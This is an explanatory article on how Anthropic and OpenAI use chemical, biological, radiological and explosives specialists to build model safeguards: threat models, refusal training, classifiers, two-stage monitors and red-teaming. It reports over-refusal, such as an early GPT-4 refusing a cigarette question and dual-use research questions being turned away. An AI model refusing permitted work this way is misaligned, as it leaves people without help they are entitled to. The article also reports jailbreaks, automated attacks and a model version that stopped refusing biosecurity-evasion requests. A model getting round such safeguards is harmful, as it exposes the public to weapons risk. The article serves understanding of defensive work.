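# Why AI developers hire chemical, explosives and radiological weapons specialists to write safeguards for their models

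## What the hazards are and what a safeguard does

Companies that build large AI models recruit specialists in chemical weapons, explosives, dirty bombs and nuclear weapons to help keep the models from assisting anyone who tries to build such things. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models, have all advertised these jobs, often using the term "subject-matter experts." The work covers the written rules on what a model may discuss, tests of what it can do, and filters that catch dangerous conversations. Job listings show what a company wants, but not whom it hired or whether the new hire made anyone safer.

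The usual name for the field is CBRNE, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. The shorter CBRN leaves explosives out.

### What holds an attacker back

The five hazards have little in common physically. The useful way to distinguish them for preventing an attack is by what an attacker would find hardest to get.

What limits an attacker who wants chemical weapons is mostly skill, and after that materials. An attacker can read about many poisons, including VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents, which chemists developed in the twentieth century. But the security scholar Margaret Kosal points out in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024) that producing such a compound, and handling it safely until use, takes sophisticated chemistry, engineering and materials.

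Skill is also the main barrier to biological weapons, and the worry about AI is most direct for these weapons. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) describes a "de-skilling" effect, in which software that designs experiments and predicts their results could give small groups abilities that once belonged to states and specialised institutions. Scale also works differently because an infectious agent, unlike a chemical, can multiply after its release.

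A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes the industrial capacity of a state. Governments also keep the design knowledge secret, which protects everyone but makes it hard for an AI company's own staff to check whether a model's answer comes close to classified information.

A radiological dispersal device, or dirty bomb, uses an ordinary explosive to spread radioactive material and causes no nuclear explosion. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Dirty Bombs*, the main difficulty is getting the radioactive material. Hospitals, research facilities and building sites use such material every day, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* (2022) reports more than 22,000 US licences for it. The same backgrounder states that the vast majority of this material would not be useful in a dirty bomb.

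Explosives are the most ordinary of the five hazards. Mines and demolition firms use them, and the general knowledge about them is old. An attacker faces two limits. The harm stays near the blast, and a seller or the police may well notice someone gathering enough material for a large bomb.

An ordinary bomb shares a category with nerve agents and plutonium largely because the US Congress put it there. The U.S. Code (2020) defines "weapon of mass destruction" to include any "destructive device", alongside weapons that work through toxic chemicals, biological agents or radiation. The definition sets no minimum number of victims. Congress added explosives to the definition in a 1994 crime law. It later made it a separate offence to make, possess or use a dirty bomb, under the U.S. Code's *Radiological dispersal devices* section.

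According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and the explosive itself would do more harm than the radiation. The NRC prefers to call a dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption" because it would cause panic, contaminate property and require a costly cleanup. A nuclear bomb's explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's.

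The CBRNE grouping (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) makes more sense as a list of emergencies that call for the same responders. The US Army has run a single CBRNE command since 2004. The grouping also suits dirty bombs, which use explosives to spread radioactive material, so judging a question about one requires some knowledge of both. For someone writing rules for an AI model, copying the statute would put a question about a pipe bomb in the same class as one about the nerve agent VX, while sorting by likely deaths would put the dirty bomb much further down the list.

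### Dual use, uplift and threat models

Dual-use knowledge can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Nearly everything in the CBRNE fields is dual-use to some degree. The best-known demonstration with AI came from a small drug company in 2022.

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that used machine learning to look for new medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a talk on how such technology could be misused. The company's program proposed new molecules and scored them, rewarding predicted medical activity and penalizing predicted toxicity. For the talk, the researchers changed the program to reward toxicity instead. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that the program, running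 on the company's own server, generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical warfare agents, none of which had been in the training data. Many of the rest were new, and the model predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

Nobody made any of these molecules, and the toxicity figures are a model's predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) rightly says that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design program, but left open whether the particular molecules were poisonous. Von Csefalvay (2022) went further in *A different shade of grey*, calling the prospect of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and adding that the world already had enough such agents. Kosal similarly objects that making a known agent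 is hard, and making a new one is harder because nobody has yet studied its properties.

The critics seem to be right about the chemistry. A would-be poisoner already has candidate molecules, and a longer list removes no obstacle that matters much. But the episode also showed that experts can overlook misuse. Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors had spent decades using computers to improve health, and had worked on neurotoxins, yet they wrote of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us". Knowledgeable people acting in good faith also differed over what was safe to print. The authors cut details from the paper, and Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved it before submission, but the journal's editor and reviewers cut more.

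Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already had. A model that recites an encyclopedia article on nerve agents provides almost no uplift, however alarming the text, because the person could already read the article.

OpenAI tried an early version of this comparison on GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023. It began recruiting outside testers in August 2022, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) lists more than 50, including specialists in chemistry, nuclear risk and biological risk. They red-teamed the model, which means they acted as malicious users to find out what it would do. Their weapons tests covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical hazards, but not conventional explosives. They tried the same questions on GPT-4 and on ordinary search engines, and found that research was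 faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate.

The testers also found that GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that would delay an attacker. Longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. OpenAI concluded that people without formal scientific training were the most likely to benefit, and that access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself to produce a weapon.

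That is a fairly weak measure of uplift, because it counts hours of reading saved, and a person can save many hours without getting any closer to a weapon. OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise also did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the finding has little bearing on current models. The part worth remembering is the test's design, which compares a model with existing tools.

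To know whether saved hours matter, a developer needs a threat model, which is a written account of who might do harm, by what steps, and at which steps a model could help. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains the beginnings of one. It treats information as one of several "ingredients" of a weapon, alongside materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing often make difficult to get. How much a model's help matters depends on what makes each weapon hard to build. A model that explains radioactivity well changes very little if the hard part of a dirty bomb is obtaining the radioactive source. But if the hard part of a chemical weapon is laboratory skill, patient help with a failed procedure could matter more than any formula. Somebody has to write these judgements down, and any mistake in them carries into every rule and test that follows.

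OpenAI's choice of testers also shaped what they were likely to notice. The company acknowledged that they tended to have advanced education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking, Western countries. It also acknowledged that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms were already concerned about.

### One request, four layers

Suppose a student asks a chatbot why gold mines use sodium cyanide. The question is harmless, and the answer is in any mining textbook (cyanide dissolves gold out of ore), but the question names a deadly poison. Several layers of safeguard stand between the student and the answer, and each depends on a decision someone has already made about chemistry.

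The usage policy, the developer's published set of rules on what people may do with its models, comes first. It will forbid help with chemical weapons. Whoever writes it has to decide whether that rule covers sodium cyanide, an industrial chemical that can kill, and if so, whether it covers the chemical itself or only certain questions about it. That decision binds everyone who later works from the policy.

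The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline or limit some answers. The developer gives the model many example requests and rewards the response that the rules call for. Someone has to decide beforehand which response that is. For GPT-4, OpenAI used data from its outside experts to improve refusals of requests about making dangerous chemicals. An early version fully answered one expert's test prompt of this kind, while the released version refused it. OpenAI reported that, across all forbidden subjects, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to a request it should decline.

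Training can also make a model refuse too much. An early GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes because cigarettes are harmful, and OpenAI had to train it further to answer. The mining student could be refused in the same way.

The model might also answer when it should not. OpenAI conceded that users could still get round GPT-4's training with "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat it, so it also recommended monitoring. Part of this monitoring is done by a classifier, a separate AI system that labels a conversation as harmful or harmless and can trigger a block or a review. Its developers train it on examples that people have sorted, then choose how readily it labels a conversation harmful.

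The choice is hard because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service handles a million conversations a day and ten of them seek help with a weapon. Even a classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand will flag about 1,009 conversations a day, and 1,000 of those will be false positives from people such as students, farmers, novelists and nurses. Setting the classifier to flag less readily reduces the false positives but lets more of the ten through.

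Human review is the last layer. A person reads the flagged conversation and decides whether to clear it, restrict the account or pass the case on. If the student goes on to ask how a mine treats its waste water, or how to buy the chemical without a licence, the reviewer has to know whether the question follows naturally from an interest in gold.

To a layman, asking why salt makers use sodium ferrocyanide is practically the same as asking the first question, because both mention cyanide. A chemist sees two quite different substances. Sodium cyanide is a fast poison, but in ferrocyanide an iron atom holds the cyanide so tightly that food companies add the compound to table salt to stop it clumping. Both questions deserve an answer. A cook's follow-up questions about table salt are unlikely to need watching, but a few of the questions a stranger might ask next about sodium cyanide do.

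Machine-learning engineers sorting the pair on their own would probably treat the two alike. Blocking both would annoy people who read salt packets without improving safety, while allowing both, along with whatever came next, would mean missing the dangerous conversation. More data would not help, because a classifier learns the labels that people give it. Engineers also usually test a classifier on examples labelled by the same people under the same rules. If those people misunderstood the chemistry, the classifier repeats their error and the test counts it as correct. Measured accuracy can therefore be very high, and only someone who knows the chemistry would think to doubt it.

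Not every chemist is suited to this work. Urbina and Ekins knew a great deal about toxic molecules, but they didn't think about misuse until they received an invitation from a weapons-protection laboratory.

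## Anthropic's search for a chemical weapons and explosives specialist

In January 2026 Anthropic advertised for someone to work out how Claude should handle questions about chemical weapons and explosives. A job board carried the advertisement, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), from 13 January, with pay of $245,000 to $285,000 a year. The vacancy drew wider attention in March. Anthropic posted it on LinkedIn around the second week of the month, according to Cyber Daily's *5 years experience required* (2026), and the BBC reported on it soon afterwards. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) summarised the BBC's story on 17 March, but its headline wrongly described the advertisement as a hire.

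Mashable's *Anthropic wants to hire a weapons expert. Its not what you think* (2026) reported that some people on X took the listing for a joke and others thought of Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Hans India's *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Policy Expert After Pentagon Rift Over AI Use* described readers who assumed that the company was going into weapons. At the time, Anthropic was in a public dispute with the US Department of Defense over its refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. People who had only partly followed the dispute could easily misread "chemical weapons" in an Anthropic job title.

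An Anthropic spokesperson told Mashable that the company's rules forbid using its products to develop or design weapons, and that the new manager would join Safeguards, the team responsible for preventing misuse. The web portal GMX reported that Anthropic also told the BBC it had already created similar jobs. By July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at the company for similar work. A spokesperson said that Anthropic regularly stress-tests its systems by hiring people who understand a harm and how AI can advance it.

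After the publicity, Anthropic advertised the job again on 1 April, for San Francisco or New York, and on 28 April, for San Francisco or Washington. The 28 April listing has the same ten duties and the same pay as the January one. None of the listings shows whether Anthropic filled the post.

### What the specialist would produce

Anthropic preferred candidates with a doctorate in chemistry or chemical engineering and five to eight years or more of experience in defending against chemical weapons, explosives or both. The ideal candidate would also know how explosives work in a dirty bomb and have turned technical knowledge into usable safety rules. Experience at a weapons inspectorate, national laboratory or defence contractor would count in an applicant's favour. The formal minimum was a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and Anthropic encouraged people to apply even if they did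 not meet every qualification.

The ten duties overlap, but they can be grouped into threat models, evaluations, review of real conversations, detection tools and emergencies. To see how these differ, suppose a farmer asks Claude about the symptoms of insecticide poisoning. Many older insecticides are organophosphates, a chemical family that also includes VX and the other well-known nerve agents. The farmer has a good reason to ask, but the question looks suspicious to anyone searching conversations for chemical keywords.

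The specialist would start with threat models, which Anthropic wanted to cover a weapon's ingredients, manufacture and use. For each stage, the specialist has to judge whether an AI model's help would bring an attacker closer to a weapon. Help with some questions about manufacture would, but help with recognising and treating poisoning would not, so a farmer who asks about it should get a full answer. The threat model is an internal document that the specialist has to update as new threats appear.

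Evaluations turn that document into tests a company can run on a model. The specialist writes the questions and a method for scoring the answers. Anthropic also wanted the new manager to find the limits of a model's knowledge of dual-use chemistry. This helps the company decide how much to restrict a model, because one that explains poisoning well but fails at the hard steps of manufacture needs lighter restrictions than one that is good at both.

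The job includes reading users' real conversations with the model, because tests written in an office can't show what people actually ask. The specialist judges whether the user broke the rules in each conversation. Reviewing a few hundred conversations also shows whether the rules are any good. For example, if half of the conversations flagged for nerve agents come from farms, the rule is too broad.

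The specialist works with software engineers on detection tools. Anthropic recruits machine-learning engineers separately to train the classifiers that detect harmful behaviour, so the specialist mostly contributes the definitions and sorted examples.

Finally, the job includes emergencies, when a conversation looks dangerous and someone has to decide quickly what to do about the user's account. Anthropic's rules allow it to warn the user, limit what the account can do, or suspend or close it. Much of this reviewing later became a separate job, when Anthropic advertised analyst posts in July.

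Having one specialist write the threat model, the test questions and the classifier's definitions creates a heavy workload and leaves nobody to catch that person's mistakes. The specialist may also lack expertise in one of the two fields. Anthropic asked for experience in chemical weapons "and/or" explosives, and listed experience in both only as a bonus. A chemist who has spent a career on nerve agents may know little about bombs, and would have to rely on general knowledge for the explosives work.

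### What counts as a high-yield explosive

An explosion's yield is the energy it releases, so "high-yield" refers to the size of the blast. Chemists use "high explosive" for a substance that detonates instead of burning, whatever the amount. A detonator the size of a pencil stub contains high explosive but is not high-yield. The phrase in Anthropic's job title resembles military usage. The US armed forces long spelled out the E in CBRNE as "high-yield explosives", meaning roughly conventional bombs that could kill or injure many people.

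Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned explosives along with other weapons and dangerous materials. A revision that took effect on 15 September 2025 added a ban on developing high-yield explosives, in the same clause as biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the revision in August, summarised "some of the changes" and covered hacking, political content and law enforcement, but not weapons. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico compared the old and new wording in *Anthropic non permette di sviluppare armi con Claude* and pointed out the more specific list.

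ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a copy from an archive of company terms, preserves the clause. It gives no figure for how big an explosion has to be to fall under the clause. The general ban on explosives still barred Claude from helping with a small bomb, but someone at Anthropic had to decide which bombs to group with nerve agents and which with guns. It is reasonable to want an explosives specialist for that decision.

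Anthropic has since dropped the phrase. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), effective 12 November 2026, groups "explosive or improvised explosive devices" of any size with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and adds that the company drew on misuse it had seen over the past year, including in weapons development. The same clause now covers pipe bombs and VX, which the US Code also places in one legal category. The new wording removes a threshold that the clause never defined, but also the only hint in the public rules that some bombs matter much more than others. Any such distinction now has to be made in guidance that users do not see.

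The same revision sensibly forbids designing or modifying chemical agents to increase their lethality. Read literally, though, the rule would stop Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins from using Claude to repeat their 2022 experiment, which they ran to warn people about misuse. The policy mentions programmes through which professionals can apply for looser safeguards, but the two it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. In a later job advertisement, *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a crisp boundary is hard to define because capabilities used in civilian engineering can also contribute to a weapon.

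### Hare's first objection: the knowledge could leak

The best-known criticism of the hiring came from Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents the BBC programme *AI Decoded*. In comments to the BBC, she questioned whether it is ever safe for AI systems to handle sensitive information about explosives, chemical weapons and dirty bombs. She also objected that no international treaty or other regulation covers this kind of work. GMX reported that some experts fear the approach gives AI tools information about weapons, even if their makers instruct them not to use it.

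Anthropic's stated purpose for the job does not settle this, since well-meant work can still spread dangerous knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in 2011 for risks that come from spreading true information. A subtler kind is the attention hazard, in which someone does harm merely by pointing out which known facts are important. Both apply here, and how much they matter depends on where the specialist's knowledge ends up, which could include the model, the company's files, or the memories of its staff.

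None of the ten duties involves adding weapons knowledge to Claude, although Semafor's report that the new hire would help to train the model encouraged fears that a weapons chemist would teach it about nerve agents. Refusal training does not require adding that knowledge. The training examples can pair a dangerous question with a reply that declines to answer, without including a dangerous answer.

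Claude also doesn't need a specialist to learn chemistry, because the text developers train these models on includes a great deal of it. An early version of GPT-4 could already answer an expert's request about a dangerous chemical before any expert corrected it. If a company hired no chemists, its model would still contain the same knowledge, but the company would have fewer people who could recognise a dangerous answer.

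Refusals do reveal some information, though. If a model freely discusses nine aspects of a subject and refuses to discuss the tenth, it shows which one matters. This is almost exactly what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Specialists can reduce it by having the model refuse enough related questions that the refusals reveal little, but the model will then refuse more questions from farmers.

A more direct answer to Hare's question is to keep the dangerous material out of the training text. In August 2025, Anthropic researchers described an experiment in which they used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. The resulting model did worse on questions about such weapons but kept most of its other abilities. This approach is attractive because nobody can trick a model into revealing something it never learned. But the experiment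 does not show how thoroughly Anthropic filters the training text for any Claude model it sells. Filtering also requires specialists, since somebody has to decide which parts of organophosphate chemistry to remove and which parts farmers and doctors need.

The company's files are a more serious worry than the AI model. A good threat model gathers facts from many sources, and a qualified person has marked which ones matter, so it is more useful to an attacker than any single fact in it. An answer key for a test poses the same problem, as do the written rules for a classifier, particularly because Anthropic's method has a model generate practice conversations from those rules.

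Anthropic publishes its usage policy but not its threat models. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Those controls aim mainly to prevent theft of the weights, and they do not show how well the company protects the documents a chemist writes for it. A specialist can avoid some of the risk from a leak by marking the stage at which help becomes dangerous without writing out how to complete that stage.

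A chemical weapons expert hired for this job already knows about the weapons but would also learn where Claude's safeguards fail. Neither the January listing nor the one of 28 April mentions a security clearance, special vetting or restrictions on staff after they leave, though job advertisements often omit such terms and Anthropic's contracts may well contain them. In both listings, Anthropic expects staff to spend only a quarter of their time in an office.

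Hare's objection is therefore much stronger for the documents than for the idea of specialists teaching the model, though that idea sounds more alarming. For the documents, the case for hiring specialists depends on security that the public has to take on trust.

### Hare's second objection: no treaty covers the work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 member states, defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts, along with the ingredients for making it, unless the owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and amount suited to that use. Chlorine for a waterworks is legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone intends to gas people with it. The definition therefore covers agents that nobody has invented yet, including anything on Urbina and Ekins's list that someone made to do harm.

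Member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so. They must also make these acts crimes for people on their territory. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly make a chemical weapon or to help someone who does. A person who made a nerve agent with Claude's help would plainly break that law. Anthropic's legal position would be less clear if no employee knew about the conversation. The diplomats who finished the treaty in 1992 had no reason to consider such a case.

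The treaty's inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, check chemical plants and stockpiles. They do not check AI models or threat models, which contain no chemicals. If anything, the treaty encourages openness, because its members agree to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes as fully as possible.

The convention does not cover explosives or dirty bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against radiological weapons in 1979, but negotiators never completed it. US law forbids teaching someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the instruction to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one. Because this test depends on the teacher's intent or knowledge, it is hard to apply to a chatbot.

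Hare went too far in saying that no regulation exists. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce comparable risks. These laws cover how developers handle risk in general, but not who may write a chemical threat model or what a specialist may do after leaving.

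Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, who learn commercial and military secrets in their work, must sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. For a chemist who leaves an AI company knowing where its filters fail, the main restraints are ordinary trade-secret law and their employment contract.

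## OpenAI's chemical and biological specialists and how a model learns to refuse

In its chemical weapons advertisement, Anthropic sought one person to write the threat model, the test questions and the classifier's definitions. OpenAI has advertised similar work as four separate jobs. All four cover biological hazards as well as chemical ones, and none mentions explosives.

OpenAI's *Model Policy, Chemical & Biological Risk* is a job for a senior specialist who decides how models should handle dual-use chemistry and biology. The specialist's main product is a taxonomy, a structured list of the kinds of request a model might receive and how risky each kind is. OpenAI uses it to choose training data, write tests and set up monitoring. The listing calls for strong expertise in chemistry, biology or a related field and does not state the pay.

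OpenAI's *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* is responsible for all the safeguards, from preventing misuse to acting against users who attempt it. OpenAI advertised the job with an estimated base salary of $460,000 plus equity. Candidates needed experience in deep learning and in building safeguards at scale, but a background in biosecurity was "nice to have."

Another OpenAI job, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, involves measuring what the models can do. The researcher works on test questions, scoring rules and guidance on which scores should count as crossing a capability threshold. Company leaders use this work when they decide on a release. The job may involve export-controlled technical data, so only US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum could apply. The listing doesn't include the salary, and OpenAI has closed both research posts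 to applicants.

The fourth post, *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, is for someone who attacks the safeguards. OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical CBRN experience and offers $158,400 to $320,000 plus equity. The specialist also runs the company's "bio bounty," which rewards outside researchers for finding weaknesses.

With the work split this way, the red-teamer can catch the policy writer's mistakes. The weak point is the research lead, who makes the final technical trade-offs on biological risk but might not know much biology or chemistry. A lead who doesn't has to rely on colleagues to notice when a sensible engineering decision is scientifically unsound.

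### From a taxonomy to a trained answer

Suppose a pharmacy student asks ChatGPT how atropine, a common hospital drug, treats nerve agent poisoning. The question is harmless and covered in pharmacology textbooks, but it mentions a chemical weapon.

The question first needs a category in the specialist's taxonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's flagship model in September, uses three broad levels in its biology tests: severe, dual-use and benign. OpenAI keeps the detailed policies internal, so the categories and scores in the student's example are invented. A sensible taxonomy would have a benign category for treating poisoning, whatever poison the user names, and would put making the agent in a severe category.

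The policy then has to set how much detail the model may give in each category. For treatment, the model could give everything in a textbook. It could explain, for example, that nerve agents stop the body from clearing acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals from nerves to muscles and glands, and that atropine blocks some of the places where acetylcholine acts. For manufacture, the model could discuss history and law but not methods. Dual-use categories are harder because the specialist has to decide where general explanation becomes practical help.

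Rules like these are too abstract to train a model on directly, so developers turn them into example requests and answers. OpenAI uses invented prompts, real conversations and mixtures of the two, starting from threat scenarios that cover a wide range of dangerous agents and laboratory tasks. A specialist's example answer to the student would name the nerve agent and explain the treatment in full, to teach the model that both are allowed.

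A grader, usually another AI model, then scores answers against the written rules. Suppose the model produces three answers to the student. One explains atropine correctly, one refuses, and one explains atropine but goes on to discuss how chemists make nerve agents. The grader should give the first answer the highest score. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats the process over many prompts. This is reinforcement learning, the general method OpenAI also uses to train its models to reason.

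If the grader only took off points for dangerous content, the refusal would score as well as the good explanation, and the model would learn that refusing is always safe. The grader also has to penalise unhelpful answers to harmless questions. Someone has to decide how large that penalty should be relative to the one for a dangerous answer, and that choice largely determines how often the model turns away a pharmacy student with a harmless question.

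### Limiting the answer instead of refusing the question

Older refusal training mostly taught a model which requests to answer and which to refuse. In 2025 OpenAI introduced an approach it calls safe completion, which focuses on what the answer contains. A model can respond to a risky question as long as its answer leaves out the dangerous part.

The difference shows up if the student then asks how laboratories get nerve agents to test new antidotes. The question is reasonable, but a complete answer could describe production, so a model that can only accept or refuse has no good option. With safe completion, the model can answer nearly all of the question by explaining that a few authorised laboratories handle the real agents and that other researchers often work with less toxic related chemicals, and it can say that it will not describe how to make either.

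The approach also makes grading harder. Almost anyone can recognise a refusal, but judging whether a partial answer has left out enough takes a chemist, or a grader that applies a chemist's rules well. Several answers that are each acceptable might also help an attacker when combined. OpenAI worries less about one bad answer getting through, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help across many steps. If that is right, the safeguards mainly have to make it difficult to get help over a long series of questions. The assumption seems reasonable for someone who lacks laboratory skill, but less so for a trained chemist who needs help with only one step.

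OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, without the separate monitors, on biology prompts kept out of training. The prompts came from invented examples, red-teaming and real use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran its own test, BioTIER, on a version with safeguards switched on. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A perfect score on OpenAI's test is 1.

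| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe answers to severe-risk requests | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| OpenAI: safe answers to dual-use requests | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| OpenAI: harmless requests without over-refusal | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

In both tests, Astra was safer than its predecessor but refused more harmless questions. OpenAI found almost no unsafe answers to severe requests, while SecureBio found that the model did not refuse about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should. The two used different prompts and judged the answers by different standards. SecureBio counted only blocked answers and answers with no real substance as refusals, so a careful partial answer could pass OpenAI's test and fail SecureBio's. SecureBio has noted that answers that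 are not refusals can vary a lot in risk.

OpenAI published no matching refusal scores for chemistry. The capability tests behind its "High" rating for biological and chemical risk are also biology tests. OpenAI gives these tests priority because, it says, biological threats could be more severe, and it uses them as indicators for the whole category. This is a defensible use of limited time, but it leaves a large gap. Good refusals in virology are fairly weak evidence of good refusals in nerve agent chemistry, where the difficult steps and the innocent questions are different.

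### Monitors that use the same list

While the model runs, OpenAI's monitors check the conversation in two stages.

The first stage is a fast classifier that picks out conversations by subject alone, passing on any about biology, chemistry or hacking. Some of these classifiers use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while composing an answer. OpenAI has to retrain those classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

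The second stage is a slower AI model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules. It determines which category of the taxonomy the answer falls into, if any, and blocks the answer if that category is too risky. The student's question about atropine might well trigger the first stage because it mentions a nerve agent. The second stage should then recognise a question about treatment and let the answer through. OpenAI can accept a first stage that flags many harmless conversations, because a flag only sends the conversation to the second stage.

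For some higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers can also interrupt an answer. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while another check examines it, then either resumes or blocks the rest.

The monitors are stricter than the model's own training. OpenAI uses them to restrict some dual-use laboratory help that the model might otherwise give, including troubleshooting experiments with respiratory viruses, improving ways to grow or modify toxins, and scaling up restricted processes.

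OpenAI trains the model separately from the monitors so that they are less likely to fail on the same request. Separate training helps when a cleverly worded prompt fools one but not the other. It doesn't protect against mistakes in the taxonomy, because the policy specialist's categories shape the model, the monitors and the tests.

OpenAI tested the monitors on difficult cases from real use and from its investigators, along with invented ones. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the cases, as did OpenAI employees. The company found that the second-stage monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. OpenAI did not list chemists among the specialists, although the monitors also cover chemical weapons.

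### Paying people to break the safeguards

The red-teaming specialist would do less manual testing and more planning and judging than GPT-4's outside experts did. OpenAI wants this person to choose the scenarios, define what counts as a successful attack, and decide how serious each finding is.

Outside researchers apply to take part in the bounty, and the specialist reviews their applications and invites known experts. Participants try to defeat the safeguards on a set of challenge questions, which the specialist has to keep up to date. Before OpenAI pays an award, the specialist reviews how severe and how new the problem is, what effect it could have and how the company might fix it.

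That review needs scientific knowledge because a successful trick can still produce a useless answer, as GPT-4's testers often found. An engineer without that knowledge might pay for a confident, detailed answer about a toxin that was nonsense, or dismiss a short answer that contained the one fact an attacker was missing.

OpenAI now uses AI models, including one called GPT-Red, to do much of the work of writing jailbreaks and trying them on new models. One part of the automated testing for Astra took the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI. On a fixed set of these attacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk biology prompts and 98.2% of severe ones, compared with 5.8% and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

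The improvement is smaller than it appears from those figures, because the attacking models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models and Sol was bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra is less likely to have simply memorised the attacks. The company's cheaper GPT-6 Luna refused 73.8% of the high-risk prompts and 73% of the severe ones. A malicious user can choose which model to use, so the weakest model matters as much as the flagship. However, these tests left out the monitors that also protect Luna's users.

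Four private companies also tried to break Astra with the safeguards on. OpenAI gave them more information than ordinary users get, including which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI still expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without a redesign. It aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

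This work has to start again with each release, as tests of a newer model showed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the model that OpenAI released on 17 November. SecureBio received several versions in late October, including one with the biological monitors switched off, so that only the model's own training could make it refuse. When SecureBio asked this version for help evading biosecurity screening, it rarely refused, although earlier models had often refused such requests in the same setup.

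SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the monitors would probably have protected the public even without the fix. OpenAI had also found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted the refusal boundaries in response, according to system card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Refusals can evidently weaken from one version of a model to the next, even when the developer doesn't intend to loosen the rules.

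### What chemists and biologists lose

Every tightening of the safeguards turns away some people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as safer with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, across all subjects combined. But in biology, OpenAI's own test found about twice as many over-refusals as for GPT-5.6 Sol. In SecureBio's test, the share of harmless requests that failed to get through rose from 1% to almost 5%. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because the tests don't contain the same mix of questions that people ask.

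Even these figures probably understate how much over-refusal hinders professionals. OpenAI measures over-refusal only on requests it has labelled benign. A vaccine researcher's question about a failed virus experiment might count as dual-use, and the test scores refusals of dual-use requests as safe. A company making medicines from toxins would have the same problem. The refusals that hinder scientists most can therefore improve a model's safety score. A fairer test would include dual-use requests from verified researchers and ask other specialists whether the model's answers were good enough for the work.

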